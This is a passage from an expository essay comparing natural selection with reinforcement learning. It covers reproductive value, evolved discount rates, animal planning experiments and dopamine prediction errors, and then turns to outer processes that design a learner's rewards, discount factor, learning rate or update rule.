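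Avila, Priklopil and Lehmann (2021), in *Hamilton's rule, gradual evolution, and the optimal (feedback) control*, connect reproductive value with dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes the Bellman equation. They define reproductive value by an animal's condition as well as its age, and use it to calculate how much a change in condition, such as a little more body fat, would add to the animal's future contribution. They also distinguish traits that follow a fixed timetable from traits that respond to the animal's condition. Biologists can use such calculations to predict when a hungry animal should take risks to find food.

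In natural selection, animals with some traits leave more descendants than others. Biologists use reproductive value to predict the result from data on a single generation, but selection itself involves no stored value for a three-year-old and no comparison between expected and actual numbers of descendants.

A critic's errors, by contrast, can change what an agent learns. If a biologist misjudges a bird's reproductive value, the prediction is wrong but the birds evolve the same way. Selection therefore can't accumulate errors through bootstrapping, but it also has no critic to reduce noise, and credit comes only after the descendants have lived and died.

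### Strings of actions and strings of genes

John Holland, who invented the bucket brigade, believed that learning and evolution were fundamentally similar. Westerdale (2024) offers a mathematical version of this idea in the working paper *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference*. Its theorem is about an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed payoff, and tries to raise its average payoff per step without discounting.

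Suppose the agent makes each move more likely in proportion to the value of the state it leads to. Westerdale calls any rule of this general type a "natural plan". He shows that under such a rule, every sequence of moves becomes more or less frequent according to one formula:

change in a sequence's frequency = K × its frequency × its value

Here *K* is the learning rate. A sequence with a value of 5 grows by 5% per unit of time if *K* is 0.01. Strings of genes in a population follow the same formula if they reproduce in proportion to their value, so the learner behaves as if it contained an evolving population of action sequences.

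The two fields had seemed to use different equations because in reinforcement learning, an action's value is usually based only on what happens after it. In Westerdale's formula, a sequence's value also includes the payoffs that tend to come before it. These earlier payoffs affect how common a whole sequence becomes, but not the agent's choice between two moves from the same state, since the same past leads up to both.

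Under these assumptions the average payoff never falls, and it keeps rising until no small change would improve it. But the agent has to know the correct value of every state, and Westerdale says no real learner could keep track of them all. When the agent uses temporal-difference estimates and treats some states alike, the formula still holds, but with "false payoffs" in place of the true ones.

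Suppose the agent can't distinguish a state that gives a reward of 3 from one that gives 0, visits both equally often, and finds the same situation after each. It will behave as if both gave 1.5. Sequences that pass through the unrewarded state, which Westerdale calls freeloaders, then become more common than their rewards justify, while sequences that earn the 3 units become less common. Freeloaders are the same parasites that caused problems in Holland's bucket brigade, and they can make the average reward fall steadily.

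The proofs of several key steps are in unpublished companion papers. The result also requires an environment that responds to each action in a fixed way, and Westerdale says it doesn't extend directly to one that responds at random. In sexual species, mixing the parents' genes distorts the formula for long strings of genes.

The resemblance is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The theorem concerns the frequencies of action sequences within one learner that never dies. Those sequences have no ages and need no parents, so the theorem leaves out the deaths and population growth that determine how much a late birth counts. The theorem also does not show that natural selection credits an animal's individual actions, because the population in the comparison consists of strings of genes. A gene that makes a bird hide seeds spreads or disappears with everything else the bird inherits.

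## How far ahead evolved animals and people look

Natural selection shapes individual decisions only by favouring animals whose inherited bodies and brains tend to make them decide well, or learn to decide well, over a whole life. A squirrel's genes influence how its brain develops, but the squirrel chooses where to bury each nut. An animal may therefore store food out of fixed habit, as the imaginary seed-hiding bird might, or it may look further ahead than its ancestors needed to.

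### Three ways to store food for winter

Storing food is at least partly a fixed behaviour in squirrels. The biologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels alone, on liquid food and with nothing to dig in. When he first gave them nuts, they scratched at the bare floor and went through the movements of covering the nuts with soil. These squirrels couldn't have learned that stored food is useful in winter, so they must have inherited the habit. A fixed behaviour works from the first autumn, but it adapts poorly, so the squirrels went through the movements even on a floor where they couldn't bury anything.

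An animal can also learn from rewards during its life. Natural selection is the slow outer process that shapes the learning rule and what the animal finds rewarding, and the animal's own learning is the fast inner process. A bird that finds its store robbed can learn to hide seeds elsewhere. But an animal can learn only from mistakes it survives, so a bird that starves in January can't learn that it should have stored food in October.

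Explicit planning means representing a future situation and choosing an action because of it. A planner can give up 1 unit now to get 3 later, even if neither it nor its ancestors ever met such a trade. But planning requires a reasonably accurate idea of what is coming, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Where winter arrives at the same time every year, a fixed behaviour may do the same job with less energy.

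### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

The best-known evidence that animals learn the way temporal-difference programs do comes from dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice after a cue. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the cue instead and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

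In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the temporal-difference error follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and future rewards are not discounted. A trained monkey then values the situation after the signal at 1 and the unpredictable wait before it at 0.

| Event | Reward + next value − current value | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The signal appears | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | Burst of firing |
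| The expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Little change |
| The expected juice doesn't arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Drop in firing |

A rival account from 2022, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), holds that when a reward arrives, the animal looks back through its memory for events that tend to come before such rewards. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that dopamine in this account signals a possible causal link between two events rather than a prediction error.

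In ANCCR, credit also reaches further back in time when rewards are rarer, because the memory of an earlier event fades more slowly. In the best-fitting simulation in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), the time constant of this fading was half the usual interval between rewards. Suppose an animal makes a useful choice 100 seconds before a reward. If rewards usually come every 20 seconds, 0.005% of the memory trace is left when the reward arrives. If they come every ten minutes, 72% is left. The same simulation learns about ten times as much from each reward when rewards are ten minutes apart as when they are one minute apart, so it learns almost as much per hour from rare rewards as from frequent ones.

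Researchers disagree about which account is right. Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal gets closer to a reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports that these ramps depended on the time between trials, not on the delay from signal to reward. Temporal-difference models can produce a ramp if the discount is mild, and some researchers have proposed that different dopamine neurons use different discount factors, much as Agent57's policies do. But to fit the new results, such a model would have to assume that animals discount less when the gaps between trials are shorter, and it is unclear why they would.

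Qian and colleagues reported evidence for forward prediction. They weakened the link between a signal and a reward by giving animals extra rewards. The animals' response to the signal weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they followed a second signal. A learner that predicts forwards should behave like this, while one that only looks back from rewards seemingly shouldn't. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), which favours ANCCR, replies that animals may treat two signals for the same reward as one. Every reward would then still follow "the signal" when the second signal is present, which would protect the link. This is possible, but it adds an assumption to save the theory, much as changing the discount does for forward-prediction theories.

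The temporal-difference account still fits the original recordings well, but it now seems less certain that dopamine carries exactly that error. Either way, these mechanisms help an animal repeat what has worked before. That alone would not make a young squirrel store nuts for its first winter.

### Deriving a discount rate from natural selection

Selection could also shape how much an animal cares about later rewards. Economists and biologists have tried to calculate the discount rate that selection should favour in humans.

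The best-known estimate of evolved time preference comes from the anthropologist Alan Rogers's 1994 paper *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*. It considers a mother who can give up a small benefit to her own survival so that her daughter gets a larger one a generation later, at the age the mother is now. Because the two women benefit at the same age, their reproductive values are equal and cancel out. But the daughter has only a one-half chance of carrying a rare gene that makes her mother give up the benefit. Selection therefore neither favors nor opposes the gene if the daughter gains 2 units for each unit her mother gives up, or somewhat more if the population is growing.

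An interest rate *i* turns 1 unit into e^(iT) units over a generation of *T* years. With population growth at rate *ρ*, the break-even condition is

e^(iT) = 2·e^(ρT), so i = (ln 2)/T + ρ

Rogers takes *T* as 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and sets *ρ* to zero because the human population grew very slowly for most of our history. This gives a discount rate of 0.693/28.9, or 2.4% a year, which he considers reasonably close to real long-term interest rates. At that rate, 3 units later are worth more than 1 unit now if the delay is less than about 46 years.

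The result depends almost entirely on two numbers, the one-half and the length of a generation. If children were genetic copies of their parents, the formula would give a rate of zero. The formula also assumes that natural selection has finished adjusting human preferences and that mothers make such transfers.

Robson and Szentes (2008) challenged the last assumption in a comment published under the same title. A woman of 20 could save for her newborn daughter to use at 20, and a woman of 30 could save for hers to use at 30. The first transfer breaks even at an interest rate of (ln 2)/20, or 3.5%, and the second at 2.3%, so no single rate makes both break even. At 2.4%, each unit the younger mother saves grows to only 1.6 units, less than the 2 she needs to break even, so she shouldn't make the transfer.

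Robson and Szentes also built a small model in which mothers save for their newborn daughters, but the daughters use the savings at a younger age than their mothers were when they saved. The transfer that Rogers considered never takes place in this model, so that transfer can't determine the interest rate. They also object that Rogers measured reproductive value as if all children were alike, although a daughter who inherits savings has better prospects than one who doesn't. They accept his general approach and the importance of the one-half, but conclude that his figure of about 2% doesn't follow.

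Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, start from a simpler case in which people save only for themselves. If people die independently of one another, the discount rate is the death rate plus the population's growth rate, as in the earlier calculation for animals. They cite estimates that 1% of ten-year-old and 4% of sixty-year-old hunter-gatherers die each year. With no long-run population growth, people should therefore discount by about 1 to 4% a year, but some studies of modern people have found rates of 12 to 20%.

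One proposed explanation for the gap is disasters that hit everyone at once. Suppose a population grows by 2% in an ordinary year, when 2% of adults die, but about every 35 years a drought kills half of all people regardless of age. Long-run growth is then close to zero. The correct discount rate is 4%, although adding long-run growth to the ordinary death rate would give only 2%. A drought halves a woman's chance of living to have a later child, but it also halves the chance that any child she already has survives, so it doesn't cancel the advantage that early births gain in ordinary years.

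This explanation closes only part of the gap. The discount rate in this simple model is roughly the population's growth rate plus its death rate, which equals its birth rate. Human populations have rarely had more than about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so the ceiling is about 5%. The rest of the gap may arise because the theory concerns births and the studies concern money. Robson and Samuelson say the next step is to work out how food and other goods affect fertility at each age. Other models have the opposite difficulty. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) discusses a model in which evolution favours patient individuals even over clever ones.

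### Why young adults might discount more

The yearly discount rate depends strongly on age. Rogers also calculated rates for benefits that go to whichever family member would gain most, including the person who saved. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, he found that a woman of 20 should discount a benefit due in five years by 5.9% a year, but one due in 20 years by only 3.2% a year. She should therefore value a benefit due when she is 40 at about half its face value. For delays of more than 50 years, people of all ages should discount by about 2% a year.

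Rogers predicts that young adults discount the future more steeply than older people, and he thinks their high crime rates may reflect this. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which parents divide resources between their own survival and their children. In this model, the young may be "too impatient" and the old "too patient".

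Raising life expectancy from 20 years to 80 hardly changes Rogers's results, because a population with many deaths must also have many births to stay the same size, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The evolutionary models of Rogers and of Robson and Samuelson don't explain why people change their minds. Someone may plan on Monday to diet on Tuesday and then eat cake on Tuesday. This can happen if a reward's value falls in proportion to 1/(1 + delay), which is called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a person can choose between 1 unit on day 10 and 3 units on day 15. On day 0 the values are 1/11 = 0.09 and 3/16 = 0.19, so the person prefers to wait. On day 10 the values are 1 and 3/6 = 0.5, so the person takes the 1 unit. In the evolutionary models, discounting changes with age, so the relative weight of days 10 and 15 is the same whenever the person chooses.

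Other models allow for such conflicts. An animal may not know how risky it is to wait, as when a rival might take the food. Food that has already lasted a month is probably fairly safe, so the risk of waiting one more day seems smaller the further off that day is. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) starts from feelings of pleasure instead. It proposes that selection makes these feelings most sensitive where choices are frequent and mistakes harmful, which can make short-run interests conflict with long-run ones.

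### How long animals wait for three times as much

Laboratory tests give much shorter horizons than any of these theories. Jeffrey Stevens, Alexandra Rosati and colleagues offered monkeys and apes a choice between 2 pieces of food immediately and 6 later, which is close to the running example. They lengthened the delay until each animal chose the two options about equally often. The last two rows of the table are calculated for the same three-to-one ratio.

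| Who chooses | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin | about 8 seconds |
| Common marmoset | about 14 seconds |
| Bonobo | about 74 seconds |
| Chimpanzee | about 2 minutes |
| Person discounting money by 12 to 20% a year | 6 to 10 years |
| Person discounting at Rogers's 2.4% | 46 years |

The table exaggerates the difference between apes and people because the apes were choosing food and the people were choosing money. When Rosati, Stevens and colleagues offered university students a choice between less food now and more food in two minutes, the students waited in about a fifth of trials, while chimpanzees waited in most of them. Students can plan more than two minutes ahead, so these choices don't measure their planning horizon.

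How far ahead an animal seems to look also depends on the form of the choice. In a typical laboratory test, an animal chooses between a small early reward and a large late one, then waits for the next trial. David Stephens and Dack Anderson gave blue jays both this test and a version that resembled foraging, in which the birds decided whether to stay at a patch of food or move on. The amounts and times were equivalent, but the jays came closer to the best long-run choice in the foraging version.

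Stephens argued that both results can follow from one short-sighted rule, in which a bird always chooses the option with the most food per second until the next meal. In the laboratory test, the bird chooses between 1 pellet after 2 seconds and 3 pellets after 10, then waits 60 seconds either way.

| Situation | Options | What the rule favours | Best in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choice | 1 pellet in 2 seconds, or 3 in 10 seconds | 1 pellet (0.5 per second against 0.3) | 3 pellets |
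| Patch, after the first pellet | Stay 8 seconds for 2 more, or spend 62 seconds reaching 1 elsewhere | Stay (0.25 per second against 0.02) | Stay |

In both situations the patient bird gets 3 pellets every 70 seconds and the impatient one gets 1 every 62 seconds. The rule fails in the laboratory because it leaves out the wait after the meal. In the patch, the travel time comes before the next meal, so the rule includes it. Wild animals often decide whether to stay or leave, but they rarely choose between two rewards where taking one makes the other disappear. Selection could therefore have favoured a rule based only on the next few seconds that still works well over a day.

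Steep discounting of delayed rewards in the laboratory and good results in the wild are therefore both weak evidence about whether an animal can look ahead.

### Breakfast for scrub jays and tools for apes

Better tests of planning put an animal in a new situation where it has to prepare for a need it doesn't have yet. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues kept western scrub jays in a cage with a compartment at each end. On some mornings the jays woke up in the compartment where they got breakfast, and on others in the one where they got nothing. One evening the researchers unexpectedly let them hide pine nuts. The jays hid more in the compartment without breakfast.

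A jay might do this without thinking about the next morning if it tends to hide food in places it associates with hunger. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which each compartment provided a different food for breakfast. The jays tended to store each food in the compartment that didn't usually provide it. Hunger can't explain that result, but an inborn tendency to spread each kind of food over different places might, so the second experiment makes planning more likely without proving it.

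Apes have shown similar behaviour with tools. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. Later, the apes could pick up a tool before they had to leave the room for an hour. They took a suitable tool and brought it back more often than chance would predict. In a further test, one bonobo and one orangutan did so after 14 hours.

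Mulcahy and Call tested whether the apes had kept the tool only because they had learned to associate it with food. They removed the apparatus and rewarded the apes just for bringing the tool back. The apes brought it back less often, which suggests that they had kept it in order to use it. Still, the apes had used the tools many times before. The evidence covers only a few animals and delays of up to a night, so we can infer little from it about whether an ape could prepare a month ahead.

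The longest delay in the tool test was several hundred times the 74 seconds that bonobos would wait for extra food. An animal waiting for food must resist eating what is in front of it, while an animal carrying a tool gives up very little. A planning horizon measured in one task may therefore be a poor guide to the horizon in another.

### No single human discount rate

People's choices about money don't fit a single discount rate either. Someone who prefers $500 now to $550 in 12 months discounts by more than 10% a year. The same person may prefer $5,500 in 12 months to $5,000 now, which implies a rate below 10%. Many people would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in 12 months, although they would take the $500 now if they were receiving the money.

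Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested these and other inconsistencies on 13,629 people in 61 countries, using local currencies. The inconsistencies appeared at similar rates across this diverse sample, so they aren't peculiar to Western students. They may reflect something all human brains share, but similar experiences with money could also produce them, and the study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

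People in lower-income groups didn't choose significantly differently from others, but a population's choices clearly correlated with economic inequality and broader financial circumstances. Some apparent impatience may be a sensible reaction to such circumstances. If prices rise by 50% a year, $550 in 12 months will buy only what $367 buys today, so even a perfectly patient person should take $500 now.

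Patience also correlates with cultural attitudes. *Universal time preference* (2021), which combines several international surveys, found a correlation of 0.60 across 95 countries between patience and a measure of long-term orientation. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* (2012) describes a survey of students in 45 countries by Wang and colleagues, in which discounting had little or no correlation with income, inflation or interest rates but seemed to vary with cultural ideas about time. This fits poorly with Ruggeri and colleagues' results, in which financial circumstances played a role. Wang's participants outside the West were students of economics or business, who may have been better protected from those circumstances than most people.

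Comparing countries can't show how much of human foresight is cultural, because it misses whatever all cultures share. Every society teaches its children, and many have calendars, contracts or rules of inheritance. Such institutions make distant rewards more reliable and let people benefit from plans that nobody could have worked out alone. A farmer can store grain for a bad year because her grandparents remembered one. Medieval cathedral builders often began work they wouldn't live to see finished, and they could expect others to continue it.

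Rogers answers the cultural objection by arguing that selection also shaped the capacity for culture, so people tend to learn what selection would have favoured anyway. He doesn't think this argument is entirely correct, and he accepts that a purely genetic model predicts less well where culture matters. The argument works better for saving within a family than for leaving money to a hospital that serves strangers. Selection probably explains why people can imagine a year that nobody now alive will see. Culture seems to explain much of what they do with that ability, although no experiment has separated the two contributions.

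### From the score to the animal

Tamarins and people have the same kind of scoring horizon, which covers their whole lives and the survival of their young. Yet a tamarin stops waiting for a larger meal after 8 seconds, while some people plan for their great-grandchildren. So a long scoring horizon is not enough to produce an agent that plans far ahead, because a fixed habit or a simple rule about the next meal can bring the same long-term benefits.

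Longer planning should spread only if its advantage over those less demanding solutions outweighs the resources needed by the brain that does it. This is most likely when useful sacrifices differ from year to year, so that no single habit fits them all, and when the animal can predict the future well enough to choose among them. Human foragers plausibly met both conditions. They lived on foods that took years to learn to gather or hunt.

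Once an animal can plan in general, the scoring horizon doesn't limit how far ahead it can plan either. Robson and Szentes cite evidence that most savings in the United States benefit descendants, which selection could favour. But people also use contraception to protect a career, and leave their estates to universities instead of relatives. An ability that evolved because it helped people raise families can serve goals that leave them with fewer descendants, over longer periods than selection directly favoured.

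## Outer processes that design a learner: evolved rewards and discovered update rules

Researchers can simulate an outer process that designs a learner and an inner process in which that learner gains experience, and they can choose how far ahead results count in each. Nobody can rerun human evolution with shorter lives to see whether people would plan less far ahead, but these simulations allow similar experiments.

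### Which part of machine learning resembles evolution

An ordinary training run adjusts the policy, whereas natural selection mostly shapes how an animal learns. Once the animal is born, evolution plays no role at "runtime", as the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* puts it. On this view, a genome corresponds to whatever researchers fix before training, such as the reward function, the discount factor and the learning rate, and a life corresponds to a whole training run. OpenAI Five's training would then correspond to one animal's education rather than to the evolution of its species.

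The essay argues that the inner process is faster but may reward the wrong thing, while the outer process is scored on the result that finally counts, such as death or bankruptcy. One of its examples is a population of 30 agents that DeepMind trained in 2018 to play capture the flag. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events during a match. Between matches, a program replaced weak agents with mutated copies of better ones, judging them by whether they won. An internal reward that led agents to collect points but lose matches would therefore tend to disappear.

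One good objection to this comparison is that natural selection sometimes specifies behaviour directly, as with the squirrels that tried to bury nuts in a bare floor. Another is that a single training run can also be an outer process. The essay's example is a recurrent network trained in a maze where the reward sometimes switches sides. After training, the network tries one side, remembers a few failures and changes sides with no change to its weights, so training has produced a learner, much as evolution does. A third objection is that researchers rarely do thousands of complete training runs just to select a reward function, so the closest counterpart to evolution is partly the researchers themselves, who keep the settings that worked last time.

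The better comparison therefore depends on how much of the behaviour the animal learns. *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, 2019) describes when selection should favour learning. If the environment hardly changes over many generations, selection can produce a fixed trait, such as a zebra's stripes. If a few conditions recur and have reliable signs, selection can produce a built-in switch that responds to those signs. Some water fleas, for example, grow defensive armour when they detect predators, without learning that armour helps. Learning is most useful when conditions are too varied for a built-in list of responses, and when they change between generations but stay fairly stable within a life.

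Learning also needs enough repetition, and mistakes must not be too harmful. An animal that lives for three years can compare thousands of meals but only three winters. The later a consequence comes, the fewer chances the animal has to learn from it, and the more credit assignment is left to the outer process.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated fitness, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward that the agent learns from during that life. They then used an outer search over thousands of reward functions to find the one whose agents had the highest average fitness.

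Their first world was a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one life to the next. An agent gained 1 unit of fitness whenever it ate, and nothing for drinking. But it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The agents learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, while fitness counted all 75,000 steps of a life equally.

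Many of the 3,240 reward functions did better than any that rewarded fitness alone, with one value for having just eaten and a lower one for everything else. All of these better functions penalised thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. This reward lets an agent learn that drinking is good as soon as it drinks, whereas an agent rewarded only for fitness has to work that out from meals it eats later.

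Fitness depended on the size of the penalty and was highest when thirst reduced a hungry agent's reward by an extra 0.04. Agents with some other reward functions spent much more time not thirsty, but they ate less.

### Practising before there is any food

The second world had two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness in the first half of its life.

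Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. The table compares the best one for this version with the best reward based on fitness alone. The values come from the longer article *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010).

| Agent's situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
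| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the best reward, opening a box is less unpleasant than doing anything else while hungry. Agents therefore practised opening the empty boxes, and when food appeared at step 10,000, they could collect it almost at once. Agents with the fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point.

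The agents practised because the outer process had turned a benefit thousands of steps away into an immediate reward, not because they expected food. Halfway through the empty period, the first meal was still 5,000 steps away, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward at that distance to less than a billionth of a billionth of its value. The agents had also never found food, so they had no experience from which to predict it. Like the imaginary seed-hiding bird, they did something useful for the distant future without looking that far ahead.

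This worked because boxes contained food in the second half of every life. The boxes' positions varied, so no fixed reward could encode where to go, and each agent had to learn the route itself.

### What a shorter life changes

A reward for anything besides fitness can hinder an agent that has enough time to learn. Singh and colleagues point out that a Q-learner in an unchanging world would eventually find the best policy from a simple fitness-based reward. Their agents usually died before that, so how fast they learned mattered more than what policy they would eventually have learned.

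The best reward can depend on how long an agent lives. In a hypothetical example, one agent is rewarded only for eating. It takes 5,000 steps to learn to open boxes, and then eats once every 20 steps. A second agent is also rewarded for opening boxes. It learns in only 1,000 steps, but then eats once every 22 steps because it wastes some time on boxes it has no use for.

| Length of life | Meals, reward for food only | Meals, extra reward for opening boxes |
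|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 250 | 409 |
| 45,000 steps | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 steps | 4,750 | 4,500 |

An outer process would select the extra reward only if lives were shorter than 45,000 steps. The experiments didn't directly test this, or how the best size of the extra reward changes with the length of a life. A second version of the box world shortened lives from 20,000 steps to 10,000, but it also put food in the boxes from the beginning. The best reward there still favoured opening boxes, giving a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for it, compared with −0.05 to −0.01 for doing other things. Slow learning can therefore make the extra reward worthwhile even when the boxes aren't empty for the first half of a life.

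### A planner that ate one worm

A third experiment shows that an agent sometimes needs something other than the ability to look further ahead. The agent moved around a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only when on the same square. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor.

Unlike the Q-learners, this agent built a model of its world and calculated the best plan from that model at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and only nine squares, its planning horizon was easily long enough. But it treated its current observation as all the relevant information, so its model wrongly predicted worms where it had found them before.

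| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a larger weight on actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

With a reward for eating only, the planner usually got stuck and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The best reward gave most of its weight to actions the agent hadn't tried recently in the same square, which made it search the corridors systematically. The agent's model was still wrong, but the reward compensated for it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can help limited agents in this way.

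The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make a related argument about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible, but it helps everyone else to want food and sex for their own sake.

### Is a meal the same as fitness?

In *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, the behavioural researcher Matthias Borgstede objects to equating fitness with food, because a meal's effect on reproduction varies with an animal's circumstances and life cycle. He also considers the simulations too specific to give general results. He derives a general result that if animals behave as though they maximise reward, the value of spending a little more time on a behaviour should equal the expected effect of that extra time on fitness.

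By that definition, giving up 1 unit of fitness to gain 3 later is worth +2 at the moment of the sacrifice. An animal that felt such a reward would accept the trade even with a discount factor of 0. This fits the box experiment, although the best rewards there also made up for slow learning, which Borgstede's result does not cover. In either case, selection could attach a reward to the sacrifice only if the trade had consistently produced a net increase in fitness over many generations.

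Frankenhuis and colleagues raise a different problem with the score. The searches averaged fitness over many separate lives, but a lineage's growth compounds across generations. Suppose one type of animal leaves 3 offspring in good years and 0.2 in bad ones, while another leaves 1.2 and 1. The first has the higher average, 1.6 against 1.1. But after one good and one bad year, the first type has shrunk to 0.6 times its original number, while the second has grown to 1.2 times. An outer process that scores single lives would select a reward function that makes animals too willing to risk heavy losses in bad years for large gains in good ones.

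A simulation can avoid choosing a stand-in for fitness by letting agents reproduce. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, did this with agents that had to maintain their energy to live longer and have more children. Each agent inherited its parent's reward function with small mutations and learned from it throughout its life. Positive rewards for food evolved without being programmed in. This answers part of Borgstede's objection, because food mattered only through its effects on survival and births.

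### Adjusting the discount factor by gradient

Trying tens of thousands of reward functions is practical only in tiny worlds. Dabney and Barto (2010) replaced the search with a gradient, using a method similar to backpropagation through time to calculate how an agent's fitness would change with its reward function. Starting from random rewards, the method found high-performing ones in three small worlds, including the two with water and boxes.

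In 2018 Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver used an outer gradient to adjust the discount factor, γ, while the agent was still learning. Their method updates the agent using the current γ, scores the updated agent on new experience, and works backwards through the update to calculate whether a slightly higher or lower γ would have given a better score. On 57 Atari games, it achieved the best results reported at the time for 200 million frames of training.

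The outer score also needs a discount factor. The researchers fix it in advance, so they still decide how much the distant future matters, although the program can find a discount for the agent that makes learning easier. In the running example, an outer discount of 0.999 makes the trade worthwhile, so the outer gradient pushes the agent's own γ above the break-even point of about 0.989. An outer discount of 0.98 makes the trade a loss, so an agent with a longer horizon scores lower.

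Agent57's bandit had no such second discount because it used undiscounted scores. Xu et al.'s method gets more detailed feedback from each update, but in its simplest form it measures only γ's effect on the next update. A setting that helps now but does damage a thousand updates later would therefore look good.

### Why a short trial favours small steps

Judging a learner too early can do a lot of damage. Because a full training run of a neural network takes many thousands of steps, outer processes that choose its learning rate usually judge a rate after far fewer. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found, in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, that this makes the processes choose learning rates that are much too small.

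They explained the effect with a toy problem, a noisy quadratic cost. A simple version has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and the error

E = ½·(x² + 0.01·y²)

The error is like a valley with steep sides in the *x* direction and a gently sloping floor in the *y* direction. Training can measure the slope along *y* exactly, but its measurement of the slope along *x* contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With learning rate α, each step does the following:

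x ← x − α·(x + noise)

y ← y − α·0.01·y

A high learning rate moves *y* steadily towards zero, but it also makes *x* jump from side to side because of the noise. A low rate quickly reduces the jumping but barely moves *y*. Suppose training has been running at α = 0.5 for some time, so *x* is already jumping, and *y* is at 10. The table shows the expected error for three ways of continuing.

| Learning rate | Error after 10 steps | Error after 300 steps |
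|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Drop to 0.1 immediately | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Stay at 0.5 and drop to 0.1 for the last 10 steps | 0.62 | 0.07 |

An outer process that looks ten steps ahead lowers the learning rate immediately, because damping the fluctuations in *x* quickly reduces the error. After 300 steps, the error is more than four times as large as it would have been if the process had waited. Repeating the ten-step lookahead doesn't help, because raising the rate again would increase the error over the next ten steps.

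Wu, Ren and their co-authors then tested outer gradients on standard benchmark datasets. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, which they describe as typical of work in the area, the outer process produced learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. The poor learning-rate schedules that truncated evolution strategies found for an image classifier are consistent with this result.

This is a problem with the outer scoring horizon. More data wouldn't correct it, because the score at step 100 is better with the smaller learning rate. Breeding fruit flies only from early eggs creates a similar problem, because it doesn't select for how well their bodies last.

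### An update rule discovered from many agents

An outer process can also design the whole rule by which an agent learns. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* discovering such a rule from the experience of a large population of agents in many environments. A separate network takes in what an agent did and what followed, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The researchers left the meaning of some of these predictions unspecified. The agent moves its outputs towards the targets, and the outer gradient changes the separate network so that agents trained on its targets earn more reward.

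To keep the calculation manageable, the program followed the outer gradient back through only 20 agent updates at a time. It also used a learned value function to estimate how good the agents' actions were, counting rewards they had not yet received. This value function was used only to discover the rule, so agents that later learned by the rule didn't need it.

The value function covers only part of what the short window leaves out, because it estimates the reward an agent will receive later under its present policy, not how well the agent will be learning a thousand updates from now. A feature of the rule that slows learning at first but helps much later would therefore get no credit for that benefit.

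The discovered rule still beat all existing ones on the standard Atari benchmark, including MuZero's. It also outperformed several leading methods on difficult benchmarks that weren't used to discover it. So the outer process found a rule that works over whole training runs, even with a window of 20 updates.

One possible reason is that a good way of assigning credit can prove useful quickly and then keep working over longer delays. For example, an outer process that followed only 20 updates could not measure whether temporal-difference learning propagates reward information back a hundred steps. But it could measure the rule's success when the reward was ten steps away, and the same rule would work over a hundred steps if the agent kept using it. A learning rate is different because the value that helps most in the next few steps can be wrong for the rest of the run.

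### When a short outer horizon shortens the inner one

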